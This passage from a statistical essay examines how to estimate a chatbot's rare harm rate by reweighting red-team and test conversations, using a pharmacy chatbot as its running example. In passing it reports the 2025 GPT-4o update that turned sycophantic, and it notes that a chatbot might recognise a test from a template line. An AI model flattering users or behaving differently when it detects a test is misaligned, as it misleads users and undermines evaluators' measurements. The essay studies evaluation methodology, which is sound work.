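The experiment is weaker evidence about the tasks themselves. The classifier learned from only 40 texts, and its words and word pairs must have far outnumbered them. Without held-out predictions, it could probably have separated even two random halves of the same task. Afrin and Shihab make no claim about other ways of representing the text. Weighting did help slightly with answers from the second model, where the curve lowered the Brier score by 0.067 with weights and by 0.058 without them.

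A simple correction fitted to 16 graded target items did much better than the weighted curve, making the judge's scores worse in 9% of transfers rather than 34%. That works because wrong answers are common enough to show up in a sample that small. Sixteen graded pharmacy conversations would almost certainly all be harmless, which would leave the correction no harmful examples to fit.

### The dilemma of features

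Recording more about the input in x makes the covariate-shift assumption more plausible but overlap less plausible, because each extra detail can help a classifier tell source from target. D'Amour and colleagues describe this tension for medical and social research. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes it for text, where the same words can reveal both which group a document belongs to and what else affects the outcome.

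In the pharmacy example, if x is the full text, almost no input occurs in both the source and the target. If x contains no features, overlap is perfect and every weight is 1, but the estimate is just the unadjusted source rate. The company needs a set of features between these extremes, and which features it keeps matters more than how many.

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, sort the properties of an input by whether they differ between source and target and whether they affect the result. Properties that do both must be in x, and Chen and colleagues prove that weighting on them is enough. The user knows about some of these properties and overlooks others. Properties that do only one of these, or neither, should stay out.

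One example has two independent features. The first affects the model's performance, and its distribution is somewhat different in the target. The second has no effect on performance, but it lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. Weights based on both features are zero for every source item, so the estimate is zero whatever the model's true performance in the target. Weights based on the first feature alone give the right answer.

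### Slices written by hand

In Mandoline, the method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea, the user writes short yes-or-no rules called slices. A slice might check whether a comment contains the word "man", or whether the model's confidence in its answer was low. The method compares how often the slices apply in source and target, and allows for slices that are correlated or sometimes wrong. It then weights the source results using the slices instead of raw text or image features.

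Chen and colleagues tested it by predicting how accurate a model would be on new data. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

| Change from source to target | No weighting | Domain classifier | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces, from 1% blurry to 30% blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, new mix of identity groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
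| Sentence pairs, from one genre to many | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The slices in the first two tests came from labels already attached to the data, and described exactly what the researchers had changed. Even so, the ordinary domain classifier gave the most accurate estimate on the comments. Replacing the comment labels with simple keyword rules did not make the estimate worse, and the error was 0.10 points. The third test was harder because nobody knew everything that differed between the genres, and the slices recorded only the model's prediction and its uncertainty. Across eight models, Mandoline's largest error was 5.9 points, while the domain classifier's was 17.9, larger than the 15.6 without weighting.

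A fourth test shows how much the error depends on the choice of slices. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The target was a set of trick questions in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often does not follow from it. The source was an ordinary set with 1% of the trick questions mixed in. With a single slice for reused words, the error was 16.9 points. Slices for signs of contradiction brought it down to 11.8, slices for sentence structure to 6.9, and slices for the model's uncertainty to 5.9.

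A domain classifier trained on the text did better than all of these hand-written slices, with an error of 1.2 points, and adding its output as another slice reduced Mandoline's error to 0.6. The classifier had learned to identify the trick questions in the source perfectly. This kind of separation is helpful because the source contained some questions like the target's and the classifier found them. Separation is a problem when it leaves no source items on the target's side.

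With slices, the dilemma becomes a trade-off between two errors, which Chen and colleagues bound separately. If no slice captures a relevant difference between source and target, the estimate has an error that more data will not reduce. The random error shrinks with more source data but grows with the largest weight, so adding a slice that separates source from target can increase it. The pharmacy might write slices for messages that name a controlled drug, ask for a maximum dose or mention another person's medicine. Even then, the precision in the table would probably not be enough, because an error of 0.12 percentage points, though small for a model's accuracy, is twice the pharmacy's entire harm rate.

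### Learned feature spaces

A developer can also have a model learn which features to keep. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study questions such as how a polite tone affects a document's reception. The text fully determines whether a document is polite, so overlap appears to fail. They train a representation that keeps the information needed for a fair comparison and drops whatever predicts only the tone. The pharmacy could similarly train a network to predict harm, then train its domain classifier on that network's internal features instead of a general embedding.

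The extreme form of this approach keeps only a single number, the predicted risk. D'Amour and colleagues discuss such a score, which captures everything about a person that bears on the outcome. Overlap in the score is often easier to achieve than overlap in all the features. For the pharmacy, it would require only that the source contain conversations at every level of risk found in the target. But the company would have to learn to predict risk from a source with about 200 harmful conversations. If customers phrase a dangerous request in a way that no red-teamer tried, the network may score it as harmless, and the source will then seem to cover it.

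Choi and colleagues train a reversible transformation that maps both datasets into one compact region, and then estimate the ratio there. Because the transformation is reversible, the ratio for each input stays the same, and in their experiments the estimates improved. But Srivastava and colleagues object that a reversible transformation discards no information, so the divergence between source and target also stays the same. In their test, where the true divergence was 200 nats, the method estimated only 15. A feature space can improve overlap only by discarding information, and its designer has to assume that the discarded information does not affect harm.

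*The Confounder Trap* makes such an assumption explicit. An analyst first removes direct signs of a text's group, for example by deleting a list of words. The analyst then assumes that any remaining difference between the groups reflects attributes the analysis should adjust for.

### Formatting and intent

Suppose the tool that exported the source conversations added a template line such as "Test case 114" to all but 10 of them, spread evenly over the three kinds. The line doesn't affect the chatbot's answers, and no customer's message contains it. If x includes the line, the domain classifier is over 99.9% accurate, the 9,990 marked conversations get a weight of zero, and the other ten get weights a thousand times larger than before. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten is harmful, in which case the estimate is zero. One harmful misuse attempt among them would add 0.0025 to the estimate,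 which is four times the true harm rate. If the company leaves the line out of x, it recovers the original weights and the correct estimate.

The company should check whether the line affects the chatbot's answers, because a chatbot might recognise a test from it. It can have the chatbot answer the same source prompts with and without the line, and grade both sets of answers. If the line changes the risk, dropping it from x would bias the estimate. It would then be better to delete the line from the prompts themselves and use only the answers given without it.

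**A stated purpose.** Now suppose that some misuse attempts state a harmful purpose and others hide it. The chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of the first group and 21% of the second. Testers often work from lists of openly harmful requests, so 80% of the misuse attempts in the source state their purpose, compared with 20% of those from customers. The average risk of a misuse attempt is still 0.05 in the source, but it is 0.17 in the target:

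source: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05

target: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.17

The pharmacy's true harm rate is now 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.17 = 0.00179. Weighting by the three kinds of conversation still gives 0.00059, a third of the true rate. If x also records whether the purpose is stated, the weight is 0.00625 for open attempts and 0.1 for hidden ones, and the estimate is correct. Adding this feature barely reduces overlap, since both weights are small.

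The classifier's accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to include either feature. Adding the template line raises accuracy from 79% to almost 100% but ruins the estimate. Adding the stated purpose leaves accuracy at 79%, because both groups of misuse attempts still come mostly from the source, yet the estimate is badly wrong without that feature.

Real features are seldom so easy to sort. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied 18 collections of harmless prompts and attacks on language models, about 105,000 in all. A classifier using a language model's internal activations identified which collection a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, and one using a more interpretable set of features derived from those activations did so 96.6% of the time. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the collection lowered an attack detector's accuracy on collections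 it had not trained on by 1.75 points on average, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that the 16 directions carried more than formatting and house style, since removing those alone should have improved accuracy. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 21.4 points on one collection to a loss of 34.4 on another.

Fomin takes this as a sign, though not proof, that some of the features that identify a collection also identify an attack. The two kinds of features are especially hard to separate because many of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Red-team sets have the same problem, so a developer who automatically removes every feature that distinguishes source from target may also remove features that indicate danger.

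Sometimes no choice of features works. If every red-teamer states a harmful purpose and every customer who has one hides it, the pharmacy's true harm rate is 0.00219. If x includes the stated purpose, the source contains no misuse attempts like the customers', and the estimate falls to 0.00009. If x leaves it out, the weights look as good as before, but the estimate is still only 0.00019, because the source shows only how the chatbot handles misuse attempts that state their purpose. The company would need red-teamers to write requests that hide their purpose, or graded conversations in which customers hid theirs.

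## Why overlap fails for rare harms

A gap in the source that affects 0.2% of target traffic matters little for most purposes. For example, it can change an estimate of a model's average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the pharmacy's harm rate is only 0.059%, so the same gap could hide more than three times as much harm as the company has measured. Rare harms also tend to come from rare kinds of conversation, which a sample of source or target traffic can easily miss.

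### A harmful type missing from the source

Suppose 0.2% of the pharmacy's conversations come from parents who have given a child an adult medicine, and the source contains no such conversations. The share of ordinary questions falls to 89.8%, and the rest of the example stays the same. The harm rate is still 0.00059 if the chatbot always answers these parents safely, but 0.00259 if it always answers them harmfully. The source grades are consistent with any rate in this range, and collecting more of them would not narrow it.

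The general bound follows from splitting the target in two. Let u be the share of target conversations whose inputs never occur in the source. Then:

target harm rate

= sum over covered x of p_T(x) × h(x) + sum over uncovered x of p_T(x) × h(x)

= source mean of w(X)Y + u × (average risk of the uncovered inputs)

The average risk lies between 0 and 1, so

source mean of w(X)Y ≤ target harm rate ≤ source mean of w(X)Y + u.

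Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, prove a version of this for medical and social research that estimates a treatment's average effect. Their interval is informative if the uncovered share is small compared with the effect. If a treatment cuts mortality by five percentage points, an uncovered share of 0.2% hardly matters. For a harm rate, the same condition is very hard to meet. To keep the upper limit within 10% of the pharmacy's measured rate, u could be at most 0.000059, or about one conversation in 17,000.

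The company would struggle to show that u is so small. Even if it could recognise every uncovered conversation and found none among the 20,000 in its logs, it could only conclude from the rule of three that u is below 0.00015, which is a quarter of the harm rate. It would need about 51,000 logged conversations to meet the 10% standard.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies the same problem in recommender systems. A company wants to use old logs to judge a new way of choosing what to show its users, but the logs contain no outcomes for items that the old system never showed. The paper defines the support divergence as the share of the new system's choices that are such items, and proves that the weighted estimate is too low by exactly this share times the average outcome on those choices. If 20% of the parents' conversations end in harm, the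 pharmacy's estimate is too low by 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004. This error is bias, so clipping the weights, which reduces variance, does not reduce it.

The gap lowers the true average of the weights from 1 to 0.998, because the source covers only 99.8% of the target. But the average of 10,000 weights has a standard error of about 0.009, which is too large to reveal a shortfall of 0.002. The company would need about 850,000 source conversations for the shortfall to reach two standard errors. Self-normalising hides the gap completely, because it amounts to assuming that uncovered conversations are as risky on average as covered ones. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which studies advertising on a search engine, warns that this kind of normalising gives erroneous results when the data leave some areas poorly explored.

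Reading the logs is a better check. About 40 of the 20,000 logged conversations should come from these parents. If the domain classifier recognises their messages as a separate type, it will give them a c(x) close to 1, and an employee who read the highest-scoring messages would find them quickly. The check fails if the classifier does not distinguish them from ordinary questions about children's medicines.

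The company could also narrow the interval by assuming that similar inputs carry similar risks. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) splits the target into covered and uncovered parts and derives limits for the uncovered part from such smoothness assumptions. If the pharmacists assumed that the parents' questions are no riskier than misuse attempts, the upper limit would fall from 0.00259 to 0.00069. The source has no data on such questions, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

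Developers do overlook whole categories of harm. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the company had no deployment evaluations that tracked sycophancy. Unlike in the pharmacy's case, the test conversations may well have included examples of the harm, but nobody was grading for it. Reweighting would not have helped here either, because there were no sycophancy grades to reweight.

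Later that year, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only at that point. That share is half the pharmacy's entire harm rate, so it is not negligible.

### A type too rare for the classifier to learn

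Even if the source contains many examples of a harmful type, the estimate can still be wrong, because the weight also depends on how common that type is in the target. The table gives the chance that a sample of target inputs contains no examples of the type.

| Share of target | 500 inputs | 20,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (misuse attempts) | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.2% | 37% | practically 0 |
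| 0.01% | 95% | 14% |

If the classifier can recognise a type of input but never sees it in the target sample, it learns that the type belongs to the source. The type's weight falls to nearly zero, and the harm it causes disappears from the estimate. A sample that does contain the type can be just as misleading, because it can greatly overstate the type's share. If a type makes up 0.01% of the target, a sample of 500 that contains it will usually contain it only once, which gives an estimated share of 0.2%, twenty times too high.

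A classifier rarely learns a separate weight for such a small group. It extrapolates, giving these inputs roughly the weight of the inputs they most resemble. Suppose some users try to get the chatbot to accept a forged prescription. These attempts replace ordinary questions in 0.01% of the target and 1% of the source, and half of them end in harm. Their correct weight is 0.01, and they raise the true harm rate by 0.00005, to 0.00064. The next table shows how much harm the weighted estimate would attribute to them if the classifier could not tell them from another kind of conversation.

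| Treated as | Weight | Estimated addition to harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate type | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 0.025 | 0.00012 |
| Ambiguous dosage questions | 0.56 | 0.0028 |
| Ordinary questions | 2 | 0.01 |

The last row is quite plausible, since a forger has good reason to write like an ordinary customer asking for a refill. In that case, the total estimate would be over sixteen times the true rate. A calibration check would not reveal the error, because a prediction of 0.8 is correct for forgers and ordinary customers combined.

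Collecting more logs reduces the error only slowly. The pharmacy's 20,000 conversations should include about two attempts with forged prescriptions. The company would need 100,000 conversations to expect ten, and its estimate of their share would still have a relative error of about 32%. If the company already suspects this type of fraud, it can search the logs for it directly instead of hoping that a general-purpose classifier will learn it.

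### A type the source barely contains

Scarcity on the source side does more damage than scarcity on the target side. Susmann and colleagues distinguish structural violations of overlap, where a group cannot appear on one side, from practical violations, where the group is so unlikely to appear that a sample contains few or none of its members.

Suppose, in the original example with three kinds of conversation, that almost all of the red-teamers' prompts are elaborate attacks that no customer would send. These make up 39.99% of the source and get a weight of zero. Only 0.01% of the source, or one conversation in 10,000, resembles customers' misuse attempts. Those attempts still make up 1% of the target and still lead to harm with probability 0.05, so the true harm rate is 0.00059. Their weight is now 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. No weight exceeds 100, so strict overlap holds in the one-sided form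 that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

The estimate now depends almost entirely on whether the source contains a harmful conversation of this type. About 95% of the time it contains none, so all the measured harm comes from dosage questions and the estimate is around 0.00009, less than a sixth of the true rate. Nearly all the rest of the time it contains one, which adds 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 and makes the estimate about 17 times too high. These errors would cancel over many repetitions, because 0.00009 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00059, but the company has only one source.

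By the harm-specific variance formula, this source is equivalent to about 118 graded target conversations, fewer than the 500 the pharmacists have already graded. The usual effective sample size is about 3,500, and it rises to about 5,300 in the 37% of cases where the source contains no conversation of this type. Elvira and colleagues point out that the usual formula never gives a value below 1, even for an estimator with infinite variance, for which the correct value is zero.

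The observed variance doesn't reveal the problem either. If two dosage questions end in harm and no misuse attempt does, the estimate is 0.00012 with an apparent standard error of 0.00008, and the usual 95% interval excludes the true rate. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that when the sample is too small, such an estimate approximates the probability of a smaller event contained in the one of interest. For the pharmacy, the smaller event is harm from dosage questions. The sample size at which the paper's estimates become accurate agrees with the threshold that Chatterjee and Diaconis derived. The scarcity of misuse attempts raises the pharmacy's threshold from 69 source conversations to about 78,000.

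Clipping is the standard response to a weight of 100. The table shows its effect when the source contains one conversation of this type.

| Treatment of the weight of 100 | Usual effective sample size | Typical estimate if that conversation is safe | Typical estimate if it is harmful | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 3,500 | 0.00009 | 0.0101 | 0.00059 |
| Cap it at 10 | 5,300 | 0.00009 | 0.0011 | 0.00014 |
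| Cap it at 2 | 5,300 | 0.00009 | 0.00029 | 0.00010 |
| Set it to zero | 5,300 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |

Clipping the weights removes the occasional large overestimate, but the company still gets the underestimate it would probably have gotten without clipping. Clipping raises the effective sample size by half and lowers the average estimate to a quarter of the true rate or less.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* has a more honest use for clipping. It sets every weight above a limit to zero, then adds back the most harm that the discarded part of the target could cause. For an outcome between 0 and 1, this gives:

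clipped estimate ≤ target harm rate ≤ clipped estimate + (1 − average clipped weight).

Without the misuse attempts, the pharmacy's weights average 0.99, so the harm rate lies between about 0.00009 and 0.01009, before allowing for sampling error. This is the earlier bound, but with thinly covered conversations counted as uncovered. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) recommends treating thinly covered and uncovered regions the same way, because a region can be formally covered and still have too little data for a reliable estimate.

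Discarding data in this way can even tighten the upper limit. If the company kept the single misuse attempt, the gamma interval for weighted counts would have an upper limit of about 3.7%, although misuse attempts make up only 1% of the traffic. The analyst chooses where to draw the line between covered and uncovered, and Susmann and colleagues provide intervals that remain valid when the analyst tries several cut-offs and reports the narrowest one.

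Sampling error in the clipped estimate is about ±0.00014, while the uncertainty from poor coverage is 0.01, some 70 times as large. Another 10,000 conversations from the same source would therefore barely help, and the company needs examples of a different kind. In the advertising study, clipped weighting worked well within the range that the data covered. The researchers randomly varied the threshold for showing ads prominently on 22 million pages of Bing search results, and used the weighted results to predict the effect of other thresholds. Their predictions closely matched a separate batch of traffic with the threshold set 18% lower. Outside the range they had tried, the uncertainty from poor coverage grew sharply. Unlike the pharmacy, they knew the weights, because they had done the randomising themselves.

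### A cue that the features omit

In the cases above, a careful analyst who could recognise the type might find a gap or a very large weight. But if the features omit the cue that makes a conversation dangerous, as in the earlier example of misuse attempts that hide their purpose, the analyst will find neither.

Consider the ambiguous dosage questions again. Let the danger come entirely from questions that mention a hazardous quantity, which lead to harm with probability 0.02. Testers seldom mention such quantities, so they appear in 5% of the source's dosage questions, and the average risk there is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, as before. Customers mention them in 40% of theirs, which makes the average risk 0.008. The pharmacy's true harm rate is

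0.09 × 0.008 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00122.

If the features record that a message is about dosage but not the quantity, the weights and the estimate are the same as in the original example. The largest weight is 2, the effective sample size is 5,400 and the weights average 1, yet the estimate is 0.00059, less than half the true rate. If the testers had never mentioned a hazardous quantity, the estimate would be 0.0005 and those three checks would still look fine. Including the quantity in x would correct the estimate in the first case and might reveal the missing test messages in the second.

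Text embeddings may well lose this kind of detail. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For a question about who owns more than 15% of a company, one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model passed if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. The models averaged 54% across all number formats, where guessing would score 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%. Accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was no better than chance.

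Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a similar weakness in a deployed tool that compares embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. One instruction was to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness. When "withhold" was changed to "administer", the two versions had a similarity of 0.96, where identical texts score 1, and the tool approved the change. It approved all 56 meaning-changing edits in the test, and changes of quantity were among the hardest to detect from its scores. The study is small, with only ten pairs of texts per condition in its main experiment.

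Both studies measured the distance between whole embeddings. A domain classifier can give more importance to particular directions in the embedding, so it may be able to use details that barely affect that distance. The choice of embedding model also matters. In Frias's tests, the two strongest models ranked a faithful paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time when both shared the same number of words with the original. The pharmacy could check its own features by writing pairs of questions that differ only in the dose or in one crucial word, and testing whether the features distinguish them. The results also count against the smoothness assumption described earlier, at least when similarity is measured by distance in an embedding, because two instructions can be close in the embedding and have opposite consequences for a patient.

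Sometimes the cue lies outside the message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, and that those signs may have appeared in a separate conversation. A customer's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller could be such a request, and even if x contains the whole conversation, it omits anything the customer said in an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A red-team set of single prompts contains no long exchanges, and a classifier that receives only single messages can't detect that they are missing.

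### How far public red-team sets are from ordinary chats

Kaur's July 2026 study, from the research lab of the security firm APIsec, compared two public red-team sets, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), with the opening messages of 9,089 real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot logs. Kaur represented each text both by its words and by an embedding. The red-team prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the representation, but only about 0.06 to the chat messages. The two red-team sets were also about as far from each other (distances of 0.014 to 0.022) as from the chats (0.014 to 0.020), so combining them would not necessarily produce a test set closer to ordinary traffic.

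These averages are only indirect evidence about overlap. Weighting needs only some source conversations near each kind of target conversation that can cause harm, and average similarity can be low even when those exist. Ordinary chats also vary so much that two chosen at random may have little in common. Kaur used the embedding model MiniLM-L6, which Deng and colleagues found did no better than chance on numbers, so its distances would probably not reflect a difference in dosage.

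Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, while a real deployment also receives deliberate attacks, requests in many languages and encoded messages. A red-team set could be far from ordinary chats but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none. The study therefore shows that these two sets do not represent ordinary traffic, but it does not show how well they represent misuse.

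A clean result on such a set is also weak evidence about rare harms, even if every prompt comes from the right distribution. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. At one in 10,000, the chance is 95%, and it is still 37% with 10,000 prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass only 0.5% of the time. Kaur therefore rejects the view that red-team sets are worthless and argues that developers should state which harm rates their tests are large enough to detect.

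### When dense red-teaming makes up for poor overlap

Red-team sets cover attacks far more densely than deployments do. In the original pharmacy example, the source contains 4,000 misuse attempts, while the logs contain only about 200. OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that show signs of emotional reliance. It would have to search more than three million messages to find as many in ordinary traffic, where the rate is 0.03%.

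Dense coverage is valuable even when a type of attack is too rare to appear in the logs. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time in the red-team data, and the company finds no examples of it in 20,000 logged conversations. The rule of three puts its share of the target below 0.00015, so it adds at most 0.00015 × 0.05 = 0.0000075 to the harm rate, about 1% of the total. Without red-team data on the attack's risk, the limit would be 0.00015, twenty times as high. The calculation works only if the company can recognise the attack in its logs and if customers who use it succeed about as often as testers do.

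The reply is therefore convincing for harms that users seek deliberately, that testers have anticipated, and that take much the same form in a test as in real use, such as requests for a known type of prohibited content. Kaur shows how informative skilled testing can be in such cases. In an illustrative example, a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

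A team looking for attacks may collect few examples of harms that arise in ordinary use, such as flattery, careless answers about dosage or bad advice at the end of a long conversation, because users can encounter these harms without attacking the model. OpenAI could build a dense test for emotional reliance once it had defined the problem, but until then no amount of red-teaming for other harms would have supplied the missing examples.

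Density can also be misleading for deliberate misuse. In the example where misuse attempts had a weight of 100, red-team prompts made up 40% of the source, but almost none resembled what customers wrote. In OpenAI's comparison of production with its challenging prompts, described earlier, extremist content appeared in production but never in the answers to the challenging prompts. A developer who wants to rely on dense coverage has to check it separately for each harm, and preferably for each way users try to cause it.

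### Attackers who change after launch

Attackers react to how the pharmacy's chatbot responds. They repeat what works, share it with others and abandon what fails, so the target distribution depends partly on the model's own weaknesses.

Misuse attempts might come in two styles that are equally common at launch, one succeeding 1% of the time and the other 9%, for an average risk of 0.05. Users then tell each other which style works better, and they start choosing each style in proportion to its success rate. The second style now accounts for 90% of attempts, which raises the average risk to 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.082 and the harm rate from 0.00059 to 0.00091. The model has not changed, and misuse attempts are still 1% of the traffic. If x distinguishes the two styles, the company can correct the estimate by computing new weights from recent logs. If x records only that a message is a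 misuse attempt, the weights and the estimate stay the same, and the estimate is now 35% too low.

If the company then blocks both styles, the attackers may move to one that the source does not contain. 1% of the target would then fall outside the source, and the harm rate could be anything from 0.00009 to 0.01009. A weighted estimate based only on the covered traffic would fall to 0.00009. The chatbot would appear six times safer than before, even though the company would no longer know how it responds to misuse.

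*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* describes how the advertising system would have performed under a different setting "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". A weighted harm rate also leaves out reactions, since it describes a population that keeps sending what it sent while the company was collecting its logs.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how fast attacks change. The dataset contains 3,900 attempts to bypass chatbots' safeguards and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of the attacks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The data are old for this field, and the researchers simulated part of the timing from the popularity of attacks on a public website. They also measured how well a detector recognises attacks, not how often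 the attacks succeed.

In their data, most change was gradual, and retraining the detector every week on its own labels was enough to keep up, although they warn that this fails when a completely new kind of attack appears. The pharmacy could also recompute its weights every week, which should work for familiar attacks that become more or less common. But recomputing them would do little for a new attack that makes up 0.01% of traffic, because it would appear about twice in 20,000 conversations and the source would have no grades for it.

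## Combining borrowed results with target results

The 500 graded target conversations give the pharmacy an unbiased estimate of its harm rate, but it is too imprecise to use alone. The estimate from the weighted source data is precise but may be biased, so the company has to decide how much to rely on each.

### Pooling and averaging

The simplest rule is to put all the grades together:

pooled rate = (harmful target + harmful source) / (graded target + graded source).

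With raw grades, the pooled rate is (0.3 + 201.5) / 10,500 = 0.0192, about 33 times the true rate. *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, which discusses medical trials that reuse patients from earlier trials, accepts such pooling only when both groups come from essentially the same study, which seldom happens. If the company replaces 201.5 with the weighted count of 5.9 harmful source conversations, the pooled rate is the correct 0.00059.

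Pooling takes no account of how precise each estimate is. Inverse-variance averaging does. Let T be the rate in the graded target conversations, B the borrowed (weighted source) rate, and V_T and V_B their variances. If the two estimates are independent and unbiased, the most precise average is

λ × B + (1 − λ) × T, with λ = V_T / (V_T + V_B).

For the pharmacy, V_T is 0.00059 × 0.99941 / 500, so the standard error of T is about 0.0011, nearly twice the harm rate. The standard error of B is about 0.00009, including the error from estimating the target shares from 20,000 logs. λ is therefore about 0.993, so the target grades hardly affect the result.

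In practice the company has to estimate V_T, and the usual formula uses the observed rate. When all 500 conversations are harmless, which happens 74% of the time, the estimated variance is zero, as if the target estimate were perfectly precise. Then λ is also zero, and so is the combined estimate of the harm rate. Calculating V_T from the borrowed rate avoids this, but the weight given to the borrowed data then depends partly on those same data.

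### How much bias squared error tolerates

The usual way to trade bias against variance is mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. By this measure B beats T as long as

bias² < V_T − V_B,

which for the pharmacy means a bias of less than about 0.0011. The borrowed estimate could average anything from almost zero to 0.0017, nearly three times the true rate, and still win.

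This reflects the weakness of the target data more than the quality of the borrowed data. If the company ignored all its data and reported a harm rate of zero, its squared error would be p², where p is the true harm rate. The expected squared error from a sample of n target conversations is p(1 − p)/n. Reporting zero therefore has the lower expected error whenever p is below 1/(n + 1), or about 0.2% for 500 conversations. At the pharmacy's true rate, the squared error from reporting zero is less than a third of the target sample's.

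In the earlier example of customers who hide their purpose, the true harm rate was 0.00179 and the borrowed estimate was 0.00059, a bias of 0.0012. The standard error of the target estimate at that rate is larger, at 0.0019. The borrowed estimate therefore has the lower squared error, and relying on it is dangerous because it misses two-thirds of the harm.

Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the best λ when the size of the bias is known:

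λ = V_T / (bias² + V_T + V_B).

The bias is unknown, so they substitute the observed difference between B and T. No rule of this kind can beat the unbiased estimate at every level of bias, so they look for the level at which each rule stops helping. In one simulation, where both estimates had the same variance, their own rule helped until the bias reached about two standard errors. Most of the rules they tested did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias was large enough to harm the combined estimate but still hard to detect.

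### When an underestimate costs more

If the pharmacy overestimates its harm rate, it may spend money on unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. If it underestimates the rate, customers may be hurt, which is worse. Yet squared error penalizes overestimates more heavily. If the true rate is p, an estimate of 2p is off by p and an estimate of p/2 is off by p/2, so the overestimate's squared error is four times as large. A tenfold overestimate has a hundred times the squared error of a tenfold underestimate.

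Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses with an adjustable balance. If the true rate is q and the estimate is a, the loss is the integral from q to a of

(t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 0, the loss is half the squared error. When α is above 1.5, underestimating by a given factor gives a larger loss than overestimating by the same factor. With α = 2 and no ε, it is the Itakura–Saito loss, which also appeared earlier as a way to fit weights. A tenfold underestimate then gives a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate gives 1.4.

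The choice of loss can change which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu estimated the probability that small language models would produce particular words or symbols, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their less biased method did best on two of three models and nearly tied on the third when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. But a rival method that tended to overestimate could do better when the loss penalized underestimates much more.

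Even under an asymmetric loss, the target-only estimate does worse than the borrowed one in the hidden-purpose example. With 500 target conversations, the target-only estimate is zero 41% of the time, and the Itakura–Saito loss for an estimate of zero is infinite. The borrowed estimate, at a third of the true rate, has a loss of only 0.9. These losses also give the company no reason to inflate its estimate. They are proper scoring rules, so whatever α is, a company that is unsure of the rate minimises its expected loss by reporting the average of the rates it considers possible.

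A company that wants to err on the safe side should report an upper limit. If underestimating the rate is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best number to report is the 95th percentile of the plausible rates. By this standard, the borrowed estimate loses its advantage in the hidden-purpose example. Its one-sided 95% limit is about 0.0007, well below the true rate of 0.0018, because the limit allows for sampling error but not for bias. Finding no failures in 500 target conversations gives a limit of 0.006, which is loose but above the true rate.

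### Borrowing rules from clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar choice when a trial has few control patients and earlier trials have many. The American drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026), includes borrowing from earlier trials among its examples.

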